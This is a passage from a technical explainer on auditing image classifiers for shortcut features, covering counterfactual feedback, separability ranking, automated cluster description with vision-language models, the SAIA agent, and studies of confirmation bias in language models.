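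A second network, trained on balanced data without the shortcut, judged the images in place of a human expert. Delzer and Bender generated four altered versions of each training and validation image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 11 hours to judge them, and Bender and colleagues consider human feedback impractical for thousands of images. The results therefore show what CFKD can do with a reliable teacher, but they don't measure how well people perform the task.

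In Delzer and Bender's version, the expert's mistakes would have different effects. If the expert wrongly accepts an altered image, the data lose a useful example, whereas wrongly rejecting one adds an image with a false label. For example, if 2,000 of the 4,000 images show a real change of class and the expert wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, the training and validation data gain 100 images with false labels.

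CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4 per cent, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The altered tissue looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to say which class it belonged to or whether the second network had judged it correctly.

The expert also still has to answer the normative question, now one picture at a time. An expert who believes that large follicles are mature will accept a picture in which the software has only enlarged the follicle. The shortcut then stays in the model, and the mistake counts as a success in the feedback accuracy. CFKD also does not produce a stated cause, so for an audit somebody would still have to look through the rejected pictures and say what the software had changed.

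## Handing the reading to software

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and each can produce several clusters, so auditors have good reason to hand some of the reading to software. Programs can now rank classes by how suspicious they look, describe clusters in words and test those descriptions on new images. They also make mistakes, some similar to the analyst's.

### Ranking classes by how well their clusters separate

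The separability score τ in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard way of finding the direction in which groups of points differ most. For each clustering, the method measures the spread within the clusters and the spread between them:

S_w = Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)(xᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ, where i runs over the maps in cluster k

S_b = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

Here xᵢ is the position of map i in the embedding, μₖ is the mean of cluster k, and μ is the mean of all the maps. The method then finds the direction w that gives the largest value of

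R = (wᵀ S_b w) / (wᵀ S_w w)

and τ is the average of R over several clusterings.

In one dimension there is no direction to choose, so R is S_b divided by S_w. Suppose one cluster has maps at 0, 1 and 2, and another at 9, 10 and 11. The cluster means are 1 and 10, and the overall mean is 5.5. The spread within the clusters, S_w, is 4, and the spread between them, S_b, is 4.5² + 4.5² = 40.5, so R is about 10.1. If the second cluster moves to 3, 4 and 5, S_b falls to 4.5 and R to about 1.1. Each cluster counts once in S_b, however many images it has, so a small group can raise the score as much as a large one, which is useful when searching for rare shortcuts.

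The formula doesn't depend on what the images show, so R would be 10.1 whether the second cluster contained horses with a source tag or horses in snow. The score therefore measures how distinct a group is, but not whether the model is wrong to treat it differently.

The experiments support this. Among the coloured digits, the digit 1 had a high τ although its model seldom mistook other coloured digits for a 1. In the ImageNet class "garbage truck", a cluster of pictures with the same watermark lay far from the rest of the plot. But when the researchers added that watermark to every validation picture, the uncorrected model's accuracy fell only slightly, so the watermark seldom outweighed the rest of the picture. By contrast, adding the cutting pattern from "jigsaw puzzle" pictures made accuracy collapse. The paper's experiments on skin lesions and faces provide little evidence about the ranking,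 because there the researchers started from shortcuts they already knew about.

Looking for unusual images without using heatmaps worked less well. In the same paper, the researchers put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane photographs in CIFAR-10, trained a network, and ranked the photographs by how unusual the network's internal activity was. The ranking found the patched photographs hardly better than chance. It found them perfectly when they showed other objects that the researchers had mislabelled as aeroplanes, because the patch was then the network's only reason to answer "aeroplane" and not one cue among many. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which explains classifiers that use both images and text, similarly warns that legitimate inputs can look unusual while common shortcuts go undetected. An analyst can use a ranking to decide which classes to examine first, but not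 which ones to skip.

### Describing a cluster in words

Early software chose its descriptions from a list. *CB-SLICE* explains that DOMINO returns the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the slice. DOMINO returns a phrase even if nothing on the list fits, which can produce a nonsensical description.

Newer systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *VISLIX* (2025) uses one model to answer questions about individual errors and another to summarise the answers for the whole slice. *SPELUNKA* (2026) captions every image, extracts the things mentioned, such as "flat-screen" or "brick wall", merges synonyms, and records which images have each one. An analyst could use these records to count a feature inside and outside a cluster, if the captions mention details as small as a source tag. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) names single learned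 features and adds contrasting examples to the prompt. Such contrasts might help with cases like the two snow-leopard clusters, where a name based on one cluster alone would fit both.

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, describe a complete system of this type in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They embedded 887 test photographs of dogs with a version of CLIP and subtracted each breed's average embedding so that the surroundings would have more influence on the clustering. They then clustered the results and gave GPT-5 mini a collage of ten pictures from each cluster, asking it to list five shared features in order of importance. They clustered image embeddings rather than heatmaps, but the naming step would be the same.

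The software found nine clusters and left 53 per cent of the photographs unassigned. The researchers checked the leading words for eight of the clusters by hand and found that they fitted 79 to 100 per cent of the photographs. The fit is good, but the check did not test whether the words distinguish one cluster from another, and "centered" appears in the descriptions of five of the nine. The classifier did worst on a cluster described as centred subjects with cluttered backgrounds and low resolution, getting 71 per cent right compared with 90 per cent overall. But that cluster has only 14 photographs, and a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time would do at least this badly on 14 random photographs about four times in a hundred. With nine clusters to look through, one result this poor is weak evidence of a fault.

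The method did worse on 289 pictures of military vehicles taken from three videos. The clusters were well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.83, but they mostly grouped the pictures by source video. One cluster was almost entirely low-quality footage, on which the classifier was right only 44 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini described this cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor quality, which a person would have noticed. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method is not ready for full automation, though it may speed up the work.

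### An agent that tests its own descriptions

A description is more useful if the software also tests it on the model. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a program called SAIA that does this. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their experiments, writes and runs the tests. SAIA needs no clusters. It starts from a classifier and a class, such as "teddy bear", and proceeds as follows:

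1. It can retrieve the images with the highest scores for the class and summarise what they have in common.
2. It proposes features that might explain the scores, then edits images or generates new ones to see how the scores change.
3. Once it has settled on a description, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures, both showing teddy bears but only one showing the proposed feature.
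4. An image generator produces the pictures, and the classifier scores them.
5. If the two sets' average scores are too close, SAIA looks at which pictures broke the prediction and starts again, for up to ten rounds. It usually stops after two to four.

In the teddy-bear example, SAIA first settled on "educational settings". Among the new pictures, those showing direct interaction with a child scored highest, and SAIA followed up that idea in the next round. An analyst who had read a cluster of classroom pictures might have stopped at the first description.

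The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. They measured how well each description predicted whether new images would score high or low. SAIA did better than a method that named the feature from the top-scoring images alone, a similar agent that did not check its conclusion, and the best of ten such agents working independently. However, the measure favours SAIA because it closely resembles the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop. For strong dependencies, SAIA had a modest advantage in a more independent comparison, in which GPT-4 chose which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. GPT-4 preferred SAIA's 59 to 62 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

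Models with two planted features were harder. SAIA found both features in four of the five models that required both at once, but in only one of the five for which either was enough. It probably missed features because it stops once it has found a sufficient one. A person may also stop at one cause when a cluster has several.

The planted features were also easy to describe, because the researchers planted most of them using short text descriptions. A faint colour cast or a trace of image compression would be a harder test. SAIA also relies on generated pictures, which may differ in more than the proposed feature.

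### Whether a language model avoids the analyst's bias

SAIA did less well when the planted feature went against common associations, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's prior assumptions limit the hypotheses it considers and may introduce confirmation bias. Two studies from 2026 measured this bias directly, one in how models search for evidence and the other in how they respond to it.

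In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's number game. On each of up to 45 turns, the model guessed the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule. The study covered eight models, three of them both with and without an extended reasoning mode, for a total of 11 configurations. To measure confirmation bias, the researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. A low ratio means that the model mostly proposed numbers that fitted its guess.

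Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6 to 73 per cent. Configurations with higher ratios generally found more rules. The most successful, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a ratio of 0.66, so about two in five of its tests went against its guess. Reasoning alone did not produce more balanced tests. Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33 to 41 per cent but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14, or about one contrary test in eight.

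The researchers also tried two instructions designed for people. Under the first, the model had to pick a property of its last example and construct a new example that was the opposite in that respect. Under the second, which the researchers adapted from a 2006 study by Gale and Ball, it had to find two rules, one for the sets that fit the hidden rule (DAX) and one for those that do not (MED). Across the six configurations that produced reasoning traces, average success rose from 42 per cent to 55 per cent with the first instruction and 57 per cent with the second. Across the other five, the first instruction raised average success from 19 per cent to 25 per cent, but the second lowered it to 13 per cent.

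Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on answers produced under the opposites instruction, and the models then tested more widely without being told to. The training carried over to a different game, about which objects switch on a machine. It also helped an eight-billion-parameter model correct its mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and allowed up to five retries, this model solved 60 per cent of a set of competition problems, compared with 33 per cent before training. A larger model's gain was not statistically significant.

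The hidden rules were generally broad, and an agent that checks only examples that fit its current guess does worst with broad rules. An agent looking for the cause of a cluster may also face narrow rules. Still, the instruction to try opposites is easy to add to a prompt. If the last test picture had a tag on a horse, the agent would next try a horse without a tag, or a tag without a horse.

The second study, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), tested what models do with contrary evidence once they have it. Their benchmark, *DERELAB*, consists of conversations about things with invented names, so that a model cannot rely on facts it has memorised. The model receives some general rules and answers whether a conclusion holds. It then receives new facts one at a time and answers again after each. The bias gap is

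gap = (accuracy when a new fact supports the model's "yes") − (accuracy when a new fact defeats it)

In default reasoning, a general rule holds unless there is an exception. In inheritance reasoning, a property passes from a category to its members unless something blocks it. The table gives the gap for some of the models.

| Model | Gap, default reasoning | Gap, inheritance reasoning |
|---|---|---|
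| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and task that the researchers could test. Extended reasoning nearly removed it in Qwen3-32B, and the two Gemma 4 models in the table had small gaps on default reasoning. But a small gap can depend on the order of the questions. Another Gemma 4 model had no gap on default reasoning until the researchers swapped two questions, which raised it to 0.26.

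A model that always repeated its last answer would have a gap of 1, so the measure does not separate a preference for supporting evidence from a tendency to repeat answers. Either would damage an audit. GPT-5 mini correctly labelled 95 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but it changed its answer correctly only 20 per cent of the time. An agent with this habit could record an untagged picture as evidence against "source tag" and still report the tag as the cause. It is safer to use a threshold fixed in advance to decide whether the stated cause has failed.

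Neither study used images or clusters, and neither included the strongest models available by late 2026. Their figures give an auditor reason to check for this bias, but they are weaker evidence of how large it is in a current system.

### Shortcuts in the embedding

Software that groups or names images often relies on an embedding from a separate model, which may have shortcuts of its own. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) using BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides the similarity between two images among pairs of features, one from each image. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came partly from a logo in the lower left corner of both. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a test set of trucks, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent.

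Two other embedding models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself. With pictures of fish, though, all three models responded to the people rather than the fish. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to how each model learned. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, and written words help with that task. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle tends to appear in all of them.

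An embedding can therefore mislead an audit in two ways. It may group the garbage trucks with logos even if the audited classifier ignores logos, leading the analyst to blame the wrong model. Or it may sort fish pictures by the anglers and so miss a group defined by some feature of the fish. SpRAy avoids this problem when it forms clusters, because it compares the audited model's own heatmaps. But the problem returns if a vision-language model names those clusters, or if CLIP retrieves the pictures for testing a name. Repeating the analysis with an embedding trained differently is a useful check, although the fish pictures show that different embeddings can share a flaw.

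Medical images need particular care. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, represented chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on them. A classifier built on it reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the patients without the disease whose X-rays came from one of the two sources.

### The verdict still needs a written standard

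SAIA found that YOLOv8, trained to detect objects for self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This is dangerous in a car, because people also cross the road elsewhere, but it might be acceptable in software that sorts holiday photographs. Li and colleagues leave whoever will use the model to judge whether such reliance is acceptable. Software could apply a rule such as "a pedestrian's score must not fall by more than a tenth when the crosswalk is removed" more consistently than a tired analyst. Somebody with the authority to decide would first have to write the rule and specify which roads and pedestrians it covers.

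### Who proposes and who tests

Software can propose causes while a person checks them. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) measured how much checking this takes for a model that classified comments as toxic or not. Their software grouped errors that seemed to belong together and asked for confirmation only on selected cases. On several slices, it reached competitive accuracy using 2 to 10 per cent of the available labels. People had defined these slices beforehand, so the result does not show how reliably a person would answer questions about an unfamiliar group.

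The proposer and the tester can also both be programs, as long as they work separately. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model receives clusters of inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests features that might affect another model's decisions. It does not receive those decisions, so it cannot fit its suggestions to them. The software then makes pairs of applications that differ only in the suggested feature and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. To allow for multiple comparisons, it divides the significance threshold by the number of suggestions, so with 50 suggestions a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.001. An auditor could apply the same procedure to image clusters, though changing only one feature is harder in a picture than in a sentence.

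If a person proposes the cause, software can search for exceptions. In *VISLIX*, an analyst can type a query or select an area of the plot to create a hypothetical slice to examine. A search for "horse with watermark" could find tagged pictures outside the cluster. An embedding-based search may miss some of them, so finding no exceptions is weaker evidence than finding one.

Models can agree because they share a mistake, so adding more of them to a set of independent readings may not make it more reliable. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three vision-language models to compare pairs of generated images for how strongly they expressed a value. Pairs of models agreed 74 per cent of the time (kappa 0.55), and pairs of people 54 per cent (kappa 0.30). Yet the best model's agreement with the majority of people had a kappa of only 0.30, and a majority vote of the models did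 worse, at 0.15. The majority of people judged half of the 60 pairs to be about equal, while the models' majority did so for only five. People's own disagreement makes them an imperfect standard here, but a vote among models clearly did not substitute for them. Models may also all overlook small details, such as a source tag. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a vision-language model was more lenient than people towards flaws such as unreadable text in generated images.

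A person's reading is also no longer independent once they have seen the software's answer. In *OmniTaskonomy* (2026), three models labelled image questions by the ability each question tests, and four people then reviewed a sample with the labels visible. They accepted the label in 378 of 400 judgements, replaced it in 10 and were unsure in 12. This might mean that the labels were accurate or that the reviewers deferred to them. The reviewers also agreed closely with one another, with kappas of 0.91 to 0.98, but starting from the same labels could also explain that agreement. To tell deference from accuracy, an auditor could have a second group label the same items without seeing the models' labels, or add some deliberately wrong labels and count how many the reviewers accept.

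No published experiment seems to have compared these arrangements on explanation clusters. Until one does, the analyst should write down a cause for each cluster before reading the software's description. This takes a few minutes each time and preserves a reading that the software has not influenced. If the two descriptions differ, the images that fit only one are the natural place to start an intervention test.
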